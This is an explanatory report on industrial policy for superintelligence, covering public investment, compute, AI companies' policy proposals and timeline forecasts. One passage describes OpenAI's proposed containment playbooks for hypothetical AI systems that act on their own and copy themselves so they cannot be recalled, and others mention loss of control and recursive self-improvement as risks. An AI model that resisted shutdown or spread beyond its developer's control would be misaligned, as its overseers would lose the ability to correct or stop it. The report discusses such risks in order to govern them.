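# Industrial policy for superintelligence: public investment, access to compute and national capacity

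## What is industrial policy, and why would superintelligence call for it?

Industrial policy is deliberate government action to change what an economy produces. Governments have long used it to build up steel, shipbuilding, aircraft and semiconductor industries. Mainly since 2025, politicians, AI companies and research institutes have proposed using it to prepare for superintelligence, usually defined as AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. This report uses that definition unless a source uses a different one. The proposals include public money for chip factories, faster connections to the power grid, guaranteed access to computing capacity and public ownership of shares in AI companies. One of them, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026), argues that "incremental policy updates won't be enough."

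### The tools, and two cases

*The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, a review of the economic research by Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024), defines industrial policy as policy that explicitly aims to change the structure of economic activity for some public goal. The government chooses to promote one activity and, usually without saying so, passes over another. A tax credit for chip factories would qualify, but a lower tax rate for every company would not.

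The tools of industrial policy differ in who carries the risk. A grant is money that the company keeps even if the project fails. A loan must be repaid, and a loan guarantee costs the public nothing unless the borrower defaults. Tax credits usually reward companies for investments they have already made. Through procurement, the government becomes a customer, sometimes a new industry's first reliable one. Permits and exemptions from particular regulations need little public money but can determine how soon a factory or power line is built. Cheap trade finance helps domestic firms sell abroad, while export controls keep a technology away from rivals. With an equity stake, the government owns shares in a company, so the public takes part in its profits as well as its losses.

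Aiyar, Balima and colleagues (2025), economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), found that subsidised financing and direct support such as grants made up over 80 percent of the industrial policy measures that governments introduced between 2009 and 2022.

Taiwan's chip industry is a standard example of success. A state research institute, ITRI, set up United Microelectronics Corporation in 1980 and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) in 1987. According to ISDP (2025), it did so because private firms lacked the manufacturing capacity that the government's plans required. TechInsights, an industry analysis firm, puts TSMC's first funding round at $48 million. A government fund supplied 48.3 percent, the Dutch company Philips 27.5 percent, and Taiwanese companies, under government pressure, the rest. Asterisk's *The Institute Behind Taiwan's Chip Dominance* recounts that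 Philips also provided technology, while ITRI provided the workforce and training. TSMC is now the only producer of the world's most advanced chips. It is less clear how much of this success is due to the state. A speaker at a meeting of the US National Academies gave most of the credit to Taiwan's entrepreneurs, and some to the government for its timing and research support.

The failure was an AI project in Japan. In 1982 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, an attempt to overtake Western computing with machines that would reason by formal logic. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that it ran for ten years, employed around 100 young engineers and cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million. By 1992 the computer industry had turned to other approaches. The ministry offered the software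 free to anyone, including foreigners, according to a New York Times story reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. *Japan's technology policy* (Nakamura and Shibuya, 1996) objects that the project was publicly funded basic research and never aimed at commercial competitiveness. That may be a fair account of its purpose, and the project did train a generation of engineers. But its head conceded in 1992 that it had missed its "grand goals", and the ministry had stuck for a decade with a technical approach that the market was abandoning.

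The usual effect of industrial policy is modest, and famous cases are a poor guide to it. Across 58 countries, Aiyar and colleagues associate one additional direct-support measure with about 0.5 percent more value added in the targeted sector after three years. Value added in the same sample grew by an average of 6.5 percent a year. The association may not be causal, because governments do not choose sectors at random. Juhász and colleagues find the evidence more favourable in newer studies, which take more care to separate cause from coincidence. In their reading, industrial policy has typically moved resources in the direction the government wanted, sometimes with large long-term effects. Few studies establish whether the country as a whole ended up better off, which is harder to determine.

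### What an AI model needs

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which computers adjust during training by working through huge amounts of text and other data. Running the finished model takes computation for every answer, so a popular model needs many machines long after training ends. Compute is the computing power used to train and run models, and it comes mostly from specialised chips.

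Those chips are the hardest input to replace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), written by an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the then head of the data company Scale AI, has shaped much of this debate. It points out that the world relies on Taiwan alone for high-end AI chips, and that many analysts put the chance of a Chinese invasion within ten years at 10% or more. The paper argues that an invasion would hurt Western AI development far more than China's, because China spends about as much on its own chip industry every year as the entire US CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories.

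Chips run in data centres, buildings that need electricity, heavy-duty cooling and network connections. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the energy used to train one leading model to the Hiroshima bomb. That bomb released roughly 17 gigawatt-hours, which a large nuclear reactor generates in less than a day, so the total is small for a national grid. The hard part is delivering a lot of power to a single site around the clock, and then running the trained model for everyone who wants it. Aiyar and colleagues expect data centres and electric vehicles together to use more electricity by 2030 than most countries consume today.

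People and capital are scarce in a different way, because they can move. Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most US AI companies, and in one survey that Hendrycks and colleagues cite, 60 percent of non-citizens with AI doctorates working in the United States reported serious trouble with immigration. Money has been the easiest input to find. By early 2025, investment in training had doubled every year for nearly a decade. Investors kept paying partly because larger training runs had so far predictably produced better models, and OpenAI told the US government in a submission that March to expect this to continue. The company added that the cost of using AI at any given level of ability falls about tenfold every year. This does not necessarily reduce demand for chips, because people use AI more as it gets cheaper.

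### Three definitions of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the word "superintelligence" with his 2014 book of that title (Salim, 2024, *What is AI superintelligence?*). People who use the word have never agreed on exactly where the threshold lies.

Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks".

OpenAI's April 2026 paper describes superintelligence as systems that outperform the smartest humans even when those humans have AI to help them, according to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*. Read strictly, this is a demanding test, because a person with an AI assistant can normally do at least as well as the assistant alone by accepting its answer. The AI outperforms the pair only once human involvement has become useless or harmful. The definition leaves open how many tasks this has to hold for and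 by what margin. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) set a higher threshold, describing systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI", where AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that is about as able as people across most kinds of work. Press coverage loosened the 2026 wording. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) describes superintelligence as the point where AI can outperform the smartest humans, without mentioning AI assistance.

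The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank in Washington, uses the least demanding definition of superintelligence. In November 2026 it renamed its AI policy programme "Super Intelligence Policy". In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, the programme's director, Hammond, applies the term to persistent, goal-directed agents that "exceed human experts along multiple dimensions" and may soon surpass people in every cognitive domain. He writes that today's leading models already qualify "by any commonsense definition."

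How near superintelligence is depends heavily on which of these definitions one uses. Consider a model that makes a prize-worthy mathematical discovery in an afternoon, as Hammond says current ones do, but still blunders in ordinary work. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* calls this uneven ability "spikey". Such a model is already superintelligent by Hammond's definition but not by that of Hendrycks and colleagues, under which the date depends on how fast the weak spots disappear. OpenAI describes a transition "already underway" and tracks it by the length of the tasks AI can finish, which has grown from minutes of human work to hours and would reach months if progress continues. In April 2026 Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) described superintelligence as not yet existing. Seven months later Hammond wrote that it does exist.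 AI improved in between, but a good part of the disagreement is about what the word means.

### The argument in five premises

Put together from OpenAI's paper and from Hendrycks and colleagues, the general case for industrial policy runs as follows.

1. Superintelligent systems may come soon.
2. They would bring a large economic or military advantage to whoever controls them.
3. They depend on scarce physical inputs, above all chips and electricity.
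4. Markets alone will supply those inputs badly, or share the benefits badly.
5. So the state should act.

Forecasters disagree about premise 1, but they cannot debate it usefully until they agree on a definition of superintelligence. The same definition must also apply to every premise. If superintelligence only means beating experts at several things, premise 1 is easy to grant, but premise 2 needs separate support because such a system may not transform an economy or an army. A more demanding definition makes premise 2 plausible but premise 1 uncertain. A proposal therefore fails to make its case if it uses the weaker definition to show urgency and the more demanding one to show high stakes.

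Premise 2 rests on the idea that enough capable AI agents would amount to a skilled workforce, so a country could in effect turn capital into labour. Its economic power would then depend on how good its AI is and how many chips it has to run it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that superintelligence could speed up the development of every future weapon, which could leave a single state dominant. They add that even with the plans for a missile shield, a country could build it only as fast as its existing industry allows. People who want to slow AI development often accept premises 1 and 2 but conclude that states should not hurry towards something so dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They warn that rivals would probably sabotage any state's bid for sole control, and they recommend domestic chip factories along with deterrence.

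Premise 3 depends mostly on how much power and compute the build-out needs, who pays for it, and whether any country besides the United States and China can get enough of either to matter. Scarcity today does not settle this, because more factories and power plants can be built. And if the cost of a given ability really does fall tenfold a year, a country that arrives late may be able to get recent frontier abilities cheaply, though it would still be behind the current frontier.

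Free-market critics concentrate on premise 4, and they have a point about money. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves report that several private "AI Manhattan Projects" were already under way in early 2025, which suggests that investors are not holding back. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* accepts that "in normal times, the case for letting markets work on their own is strong", and reserves industrial policy for situations that existing institutions cannot handle. The better arguments for premise 4 concern particular inputs, and Juhász and colleagues describe three kinds of market failure that fit. First, a company that buys its chips from the cheapest supplier does not count the risk to national security if that supplier is cut off. Second, a power plant and the data centre that would buy its output may each be profitable only if the other is built, so that neither goes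 ahead. Third, some inputs, such as transmission lines or training for a particular trade, come largely from government, which has to decide whose needs to serve first. Only the first clearly calls for a subsidy. For the second, a public guarantee may be enough, and it costs nothing if the investments turn out well.

The other half of premise 4 is about how the gains from superintelligence are shared. OpenAI's paper warns that they could concentrate in a few firms "like OpenAI", as The Decoder reports. This concern underlies disputes over who should have access to compute and the strongest models, and whether the public should own part of the AI companies. People can share it and still believe that markets will build plenty of data centres.

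Even if the first four premises are true, premise 5 follows only if we also assume that governments would do better than the markets they correct. The classic doubts are that officials know too little and that companies will capture the policy for their own benefit. In a model by Aiyar and colleagues, a subsidised industry that starts behind its foreign rival can catch up, but if it learns half as fast as the rival, its costs are still 80 percent higher in the long run. Officials can rarely know the learning rate in advance. Juhász and colleagues answer that governments do not need to pick winners as long as they can stop supporting companies that fail. The US Department of Energy guaranteed loans both to Tesla, which prospered, and to the solar company Solyndra, which it kept backing long after the company had any prospect of success. South Korea was better at withdrawing support in the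 1970s, when companies that missed their export targets risked losing it however large or well connected they were.

Capture is the more awkward doubt for AI, because some of the most detailed proposals come from companies that would gain from them. Critics of OpenAI's paper say it serves to set the political agenda in the company's favour. That criticism bears on premise 5 whether or not the other four premises are true.

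## What have the AI companies asked governments to do?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have both published long lists of requests. In 2025 OpenAI mostly wanted the US government to help it build. In April 2026 it added requests for higher taxes on capital, a wider safety net and audits of the strongest models, including its own. Two months later the head of Anthropic asked for a government power to block the release of a dangerous model, a power OpenAI does not want the government to have.

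### OpenAI's requests in 2025

OpenAI published *AI in America*, its Economic Blueprint, in January 2025, a week before Donald Trump returned to the White House. The paper presented AI mainly as a chance for growth. OpenAI asked for one set of national rules in place of differing state laws, and for faster construction of data centres and power supply. It wrote that if the country got this right, the small developers who are "AI's Main Street" would thrive along with larger firms.

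In March, OpenAI responded to the White House's call for suggestions for its AI Action Plan. It said that computers used to take about 20 years to beat humans at a new benchmark, or standard test, and now took one or two. It asked for federal law to override state AI laws, while developers cooperated voluntarily with federal agencies. It also asked for freedom to train models on copyrighted material, an export policy that would spread American AI abroad, and more use of AI by the government.

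By October the main concern was electricity. OpenAI (2025) told the White House that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States had added 51. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. The company urged the United States to build 100 gigawatts a year, and forecast that $1 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure would produce about 5 percent GDP growth over three years.

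None of these documents contained a request for higher taxes on capital or for income support for people who lose their jobs to AI. The closest was an October request for worker training.

### The April 2026 paper

OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* on 6 April 2026. The 13-page paper makes 20 proposals, 11 on the economy and 9 on what the company calls resilience, meaning protection against misuse, accidents and loss of control. In the opening, which Patheos' *OpenAI's Proposed "Industrial Policy"* reprints, OpenAI writes that "we're beginning a transition toward superintelligence". It cites the growing length of the tasks that AI can finish as evidence. It gives no date for the end of the transition and admits that no one knows exactly how it will unfold.

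OpenAI compares the present with two periods of American reform that, in its words, "helped modernize the social contract" after industrialisation. In the Progressive Era, around 1900, governments began to regulate monopolies, food and working conditions. The New Deal of the 1930s brought Social Security, a minimum wage and a legal right to bargain collectively.

Critics dispute this history. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Welcome to the Machine*, from a free-market think tank, blames the same reforms for entrenching bureaucracy and distorting markets. Minutes' *No "New Deal" for OpenAI*, an essay by a writer who has spent his career in AI, objects that organised workers forced the New Deal on industry leaders after decades of strikes in which police, soldiers and private guards killed people, and that a workshop and an email address exert no such pressure. By the essay's count,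 every one of OpenAI's proposals matches a bill that failed or stalled, or an idea that never became a bill. That is a good reason to doubt that Congress will pass them, but it is not evidence that they would work badly. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* credits the company with a more comprehensive plan than any public body had produced.

Much of the list is not industrial policy in the usual sense. Faster expansion of the power grid fits the term, as does a network of AI-equipped laboratories in universities, community colleges and hospitals. A "Right to AI", meaning affordable access for everyone, fits less well. Portable benefits and shorter working weeks are social policy, audits are safety regulation, and a public wealth fund that pays citizens a share of AI's gains is redistribution. OpenAI describes a common method in which institutions outside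 government would test an idea and measure the results, and governments would then expand what worked through procurement, regulation and investment.

### Taxing capital and automated labour

In the United States, taxes on wages pay for a large part of the federal budget, and a separate payroll tax funds Social Security. OpenAI expects AI to shift income from wages to profits and wants taxation to shift the same way.

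If a worker earns $60,000 a year, the federal government collects about $9,200 in payroll taxes, counting the employer's half, and perhaps $5,000 in income tax. If the employer replaces the worker with software that costs $20,000, its profit rises by about $45,000, and it owes about $9,400 more in tax at the full corporate rate of 21 percent. The software company may also owe tax, but only on the part of its $20,000 that is profit. So the government loses up to a third of the revenue, and what it still collects goes into the general budget instead of Social Security.

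OpenAI's remedy, as quoted in Minutes, is that policymakers "could" raise taxes on top earners' capital gains and on corporate income, tax "sustained AI-driven returns", and explore "taxes related to automated labor". The company does not give rates, explain how to separate a firm's AI-driven returns from its other profits, or say how much tax OpenAI itself would pay.

A tax on automated labour also has to be based on something measurable, and nobody can count the workers a new company would have hired without AI. Anthropic, which lists a similar tax as a possibility, mentions charging by revenue, by computing power or by tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. These can be measured, but a charge per token would fall equally on a call centre that has dismissed its staff and on a hospital whose doctors use AI to check their diagnoses. Higher taxes on capital gains and profits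 avoid this problem because officials don't have to decide which profits came from AI.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute rejects the aim itself. It argues that a country that AI has made richer should need less government, and that the new taxes would mainly prop up programmes that already need reform. That may hold for people whose incomes rise with the economy, but it does not help someone who has lost their job and owns no shares.

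### Working hours, benefits and new jobs

OpenAI wants governments to encourage trials of a 32-hour, four-day week. According to the text NDTV quotes, pay, output and "service levels" would stay the same. Afterwards, employers would turn the hours saved into a permanently shorter week, bankable paid leave, or both.

To produce as much in 32 hours as in 40, a worker has to produce 25 percent more per hour. An employer whose staff achieved that could instead keep the 40-hour week and dismiss a fifth of them. Any incentive to shorten the week would have to compete with that saving, and OpenAI does not say how large the incentive would be or who would pay it. Nothing would oblige an employer to keep the shorter week once a trial ended. The trials might also overstate how well a shorter week works, since the companies that volunteer are probably those that expect to succeed.

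Other proposals aim to make it cheaper for firms to keep workers. OpenAI suggests incentives for firms that "retain, retrain, and invest in workers". SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI would model these on existing tax credits for research. In a collection of economists' ideas, Anthropic cites Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center, who points out that American companies can deduct the full cost of an AI system immediately but face many restrictions when they deduct the cost of training workers. A credit would partly offset that bias, but it would also pay some firms for workers they would have kept anyway.

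Portable benefits are easier to defend. Most working-age Americans get health insurance through an employer, so they can lose it when they lose their job. OpenAI proposes gradually creating accounts for healthcare, retirement savings and training that stay with a person between jobs, in education or while starting a business. It does not say who would pay into the account when the person has no employer. Minutes calls this a twenty-year-old idea, notes that Senator Mark Warner proposed legislation for it in 2019, and finds it disconnected from a paper about superintelligence. Its age could equally count in its favour, because the policy would help people who change jobs for ordinary reasons and so does not depend on any forecast about AI.

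For workers who lose their jobs, OpenAI proposes small grants and ready-made contracts to help them start AI-assisted businesses. It also wants more and better-paid jobs in childcare, eldercare, education and health. Public programmes such as Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes, already pay for much of this care. As Minutes argues, the new jobs would therefore depend on government transfers, so this proposal works only if the tax changes do.

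OpenAI proposes giving workers who keep their jobs a formal say in how their companies use AI. The paper describes this as collaboration with management and, according to the same essay, never mentions collective bargaining. Workers could state their objections, but it is unclear what would happen if management ignored them.

### A safety net with a trigger

OpenAI wants unemployment benefits to be extended without a new vote in Congress, which usually extends them after a recession has begun. Governments would first invest in "clear, real-time measurement" of AI's effects on work and wages (quoted in Research Live's *OpenAI encourages employers to convert AI efficiency gains into employee benefits*). They would track unemployment and signs that particular regions or industries were losing jobs. When the figures crossed a preset threshold, governments would automatically provide larger or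 more flexible unemployment benefits, quick cash payments, training vouchers and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse-paid job. This help would shrink as conditions improved.

The United States already has a programme of this kind. Since 1970, its Extended Benefits scheme has lengthened unemployment payments in states where unemployment is high. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) says the triggers can fire late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions as well. Automatic support is therefore practical, but how well it works depends on the formula, and OpenAI has not proposed a formula, a threshold or a source of money.

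The formula is hard to write because governments would have to decide whether the cause of a job loss matters. If the package is only for people displaced by AI, somebody has to show that AI caused the loss. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for workers who lost their jobs to imports, required that kind of proof, and many people who might have qualified never received help. A trigger based on total unemployment avoids this problem. It would also respond to a banking crisis, though that hardly seems a fault if the support is cash.

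The Competitive Enterprise Institute doubts that such support would ever shrink, since government programmes rarely do. An automatic rule would address this concern fairly well, because the formula that starts the payments would also end them unless Congress intervened.

### Audits, incident reports and containment

In the second half of the paper, OpenAI asks governments to develop standards for auditing AI models and to encourage a network of independent auditors. It expects a narrow set of highly capable models to eventually need audits both before and after release. Audits before release can test what a model can do, such as whether it can help someone attack a power grid, and whether its safeguards hold. Audits after release can find abilities that users have since discovered or that an update has added. OpenAI does not say exactly which models would need audits or what would happen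 if a model failed one.

Companies would also tell the authorities about failures, misuse and near-misses. Aviation has long relied on such reports because near-misses are far more common than crashes and reveal the same weaknesses. Companies will be tempted to report less if a regulator can use their reports to punish them. OpenAI's summary leaves open whether regulators could do this and whether reporting would be compulsory.

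The most unusual proposal is OpenAI's call for "model containment playbooks", which would set out in advance how companies and governments should respond to a dangerous model that its developer cannot easily shut down. A company can normally stop a model by switching it off on its own servers, but OpenAI describes cases where systems "cannot be easily recalled" because they act on their own and can copy themselves. A playbook would have to settle who can order a cloud provider to shut down machines, and what happens when the machines are in another country. OpenAI gives governments a role but does not specify who would have the authority to make these decisions.

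OpenAI also wants clear limits on how governments use AI, which even the Competitive Enterprise Institute welcomes. It proposes an international network of AI institutes that would share information about risks. It also recommends that leading AI companies become public benefit corporations, which must consider interests other than their shareholders'. OpenAI had already become one in October 2025. According to Minutes, no shareholder is known to have successfully sued to enforce such a company's public mission, so the recommendation would add little to what OpenAI already has to do.

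### What followed

OpenAI invited comments by email and offered fellowships and research grants worth at most $100,000, along with as much as $1 million of API credits, which pay for other people's software to use its models. It also planned discussions at a new workshop in Washington from May. On 9 June OpenAI reported more than 400 responses and stopped taking new ones. It was still considering who should receive the grants.

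The safety proposals had become more concrete by early June, when OpenAI released *A blueprint for a federal framework*, a day after the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI. OpenAI argues that the federal government should lead because no company has the government's classified intelligence, secure computing facilities or expertise in biological and nuclear defence. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models, would have the central role. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the rules would require developers to test for severe risks, publish safety plans, undergo independent audits and report incidents.

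The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes the legal design as "reverse federalism". Congress would write into federal law the main requirements of AI safety laws from California, New York and Illinois, and then bar states from regulating the same risks. OpenAI had also wanted to override state laws in March 2025, when it offered voluntary cooperation in return, but its later offer included compulsory testing. OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models and to watch for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. It proposes only that policymakers begin considering containment playbooks. In another statement, OpenAI says the rules should cover only the handful of leading laboratories, not startups or small developers.

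OpenAI would still make the final decision on releasing its models. According to a CSO Online article copied on longform.social, CAISI would assess a model before release but would have no authority to approve or block it.

### Amodei's programme

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for progressive taxation, possibly aimed at AI companies' profits, in a January 2026 essay that preceded OpenAI's April paper. He warned billionaires that if they opposed a good version of such a tax, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob" (Fortune, 2026). He published a fuller programme in June.

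Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, prefers the term "powerful AI" to superintelligence. He describes it as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thinks it likely if current trends continue for only another year or two. He first explains why he has changed his position on regulation. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, and a law written too early might have missed the important ones. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary safety rules, under which requirements that hardly matter can take up 95 percent of the compliance work. So Anthropic supported laws that only required companies to disclose their safety procedures and test results. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules, mainly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed how dangerous a frontier model could be to computer security.

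Amodei bases his proposal on aviation. Any AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to be tested by a qualified outside body, either a government agency or a private organisation authorised by the government. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three. If the results were unacceptable, the government could block the model's release or reverse it. Amodei would limit this power to the four risks and add protection against political favouritism. He does not give the compute threshold in the essay or define an unacceptable risk.

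He expects very fast economic growth and very unequal gains, with a "decent possibility" of lasting job losses. He wants better statistics, then incentives to keep people employed, and long-term income support if the losses prove large and permanent. Taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for that support.

Anthropic's framework, published alongside the essay, ties these measures to the unemployment rate.

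| Unemployment | What Anthropic proposes |
|---|---|
| About 5 percent | Investment accounts for all Americans, wage insurance, tax credits for retaining staff, training grants, easier entry to licensed occupations |
| About 10 percent | Longer unemployment benefits that start automatically, help for the hardest-hit industries, payments to people whose benefits have run out, possible rules to slow job losses |
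| Above historical peaks | Lasting income support and new taxes, with basic income and public investment funds among the options for study |

The US rate was 4.3 percent when the framework came out, according to WBOC's *Anthropic AI Disruptions*, so most of the measures in the first row were meant for the near future. Anthropic acknowledges that wage insurance did less well in Canada and Germany than in the United States, where it appears to have paid for itself, and that retention credits can keep unproductive firms in business. It also warns that some early measures could do harm if demand for human labour fell permanently, because they tie income more closely to having a job.

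The last threshold is imprecise. American unemployment reached about 25 percent in 1933, but the highest monthly rate since the Second World War was just under 15 percent, in April 2020. A government that waited for the 1933 level would act much later. The unemployment rate also leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, so Anthropic wants officials to watch wages and labour force participation too.

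So far there is little sign of the larger shock. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's own economist, Peter McCrory, saw no significant effect of AI on American jobs. The framework does cite weaker employment growth among entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. These findings are consistent with the plan, since its larger measures would begin only if unemployment rose, but they make it hard to argue that those measures are needed now.

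The rest of Amodei's programme deals with subjects that OpenAI's economic proposals mention only briefly. He wants drug regulators to prepare standards for accepting AI simulations in place of some animal tests and trials, so that a regulatory process of seven or eight years does not delay AI-designed medicines. He would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and give anyone facing government action access to AI as capable as the government's. He also proposes that democracies form a coalition to share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries.

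### Where the two companies agree and differ

The two companies support similar economic policies. Both favour higher taxes on capital if AI reduces workers' share of income, and both want citizens to have a financial stake in AI's growth. Both also support wage insurance, incentives to retain staff and unemployment benefits that expand automatically, and say that AI companies should pay the energy costs of their data centres. Neither commits to a tax rate. Anthropic says it is willing to pay its "fair share" but is not ready to advocate particular taxes for the worst scenario.

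Amodei and OpenAI disagree about whether governments should have the power to stop a release. The argument for Amodei's position is that if a test has no consequences, the decision stays with a company that loses money by waiting. The argument for OpenAI's is that officials could delay useful products or favour one developer over another, and Amodei himself wants safeguards against this. His proposal may also fail to cover automated research, the last of his four risks, because it can happen inside a laboratory before a model is released. A power to block deployment would cover it only if "deployment" included a company's own use of its models, and Amodei does not say in the essay whether it does.

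Anthropic would also support government rules and incentives to slow the rate at which firms replace workers if unemployment reached around 10 percent. It argues that the rules would have to apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others. OpenAI instead proposes helping people after they lose their jobs. The choice of trigger matters much more for rules that slow job replacement than for unemployment benefits. The US rate reached 10 percent in October 2009 because of a financial crisis, and restricting the use of AI in a similar recession could hold back the recovery without saving the jobs that the crisis had destroyed.

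## How near is superintelligence, and how much of the case depends on the date?

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The biggest piece of evidence for that forecast is an investigation of one company, Anthropic, which withheld much of what the investigators saw. If the forecast is right, many of the power plants and grid connections that industrial policy would support will be finished too late to affect who develops superintelligence or how. Other measures, such as incident reporting and a second source of advanced chips, are worth having whatever the date.

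### What the forecasters predict

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts two milestones. One, Superhuman AI Researcher, is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human researchers in the world working without any AI. All the forecasters think this will probably happen in 2027, unless somebody deliberately and substantially slows development.

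The other milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. It matches the usual definition of superintelligence, and the group gives it a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. So the group is fairly confident about automated AI research in 2027, but puts the odds of superintelligence by then at about even.

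The forecasters used several methods, most of which extend a recent trend:

- The recent rate of improvement in "research taste", meaning skill at choosing which experiments are worth running, points to July or September 2027 for the automated researcher.
- Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated point to late 2027.
- Researchers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up point to mid-2028, though the forecasters warn that such reports may be too optimistic.
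- The group's full model, restricted to scenarios that match the current pace of progress, gives February 2027.

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods depend on data from the same company.

The group has also changed its mind quickly. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027, the single year they thought most likely, though their median dates were somewhat later. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's forecasts had moved only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo, who expected the automated researcher soonest, then gave it a 50 percent chance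 of arriving before 2029. Less than three months later, the whole group expected it in 2027.

The August model gave less than a 4 percent chance to the pace of progress that the forecasters now think AI is causing. Lifland and colleagues treat this as a failure of the model and have not worked out what went wrong. It is sensible to change a forecast when new evidence appears, but a government deciding whether to pay for a power station that will run for decades should expect the forecast to change again before construction starts.

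### How fast AI research is speeding up

The evidence that changed the forecast came from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

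METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is rough, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

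When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case some of its apparent acceleration is measurement error. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers go faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the people who saw it were unsure what it showed.

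A doubling of progress would mean that AI is speeding up individual researchers by far more than twofold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why with a three-step calculation. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material.

1. AI progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. Suppose each supplies half. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If algorithms supply two thirds of progress, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.
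2. Better algorithms require both researchers' work and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of the work done. Researchers would need to do nine times as much work to improve algorithms three times as fast. Cotra allows for uncertainty about AI's share of the speed-up and arrives at a range of about four to nine.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the required speed-up is higher, perhaps tenfold.

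Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models make them about twelve times as productive. That is close to Cotra's figure, but she stresses that the true number could be much higher or lower, and people often misjudge their own productivity.

Anthropic also estimated in September that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If Claude finished that 26 percent instantly and gave no help with the rest, researchers would complete their work only about 1.35 times as fast. Most of a tenfold speed-up would therefore have to come from help with work that people still lead.

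The date depends more on whether the acceleration continues than on its current size. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. Cotra argues that if the gains compound, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But a bottleneck that appears only when AI does most of the work, such as a shortage of compute for experiments, could easily go unseen in eleven weeks at one company.

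### What AI cannot yet do alone

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether models could do a whole research project without human help (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had to invent a training method, with 3,000 hours of AI chip time each and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with a technique that people had recently invented and neither model had seen. The technique lets an AI model teach itself from its earlier mistakes.

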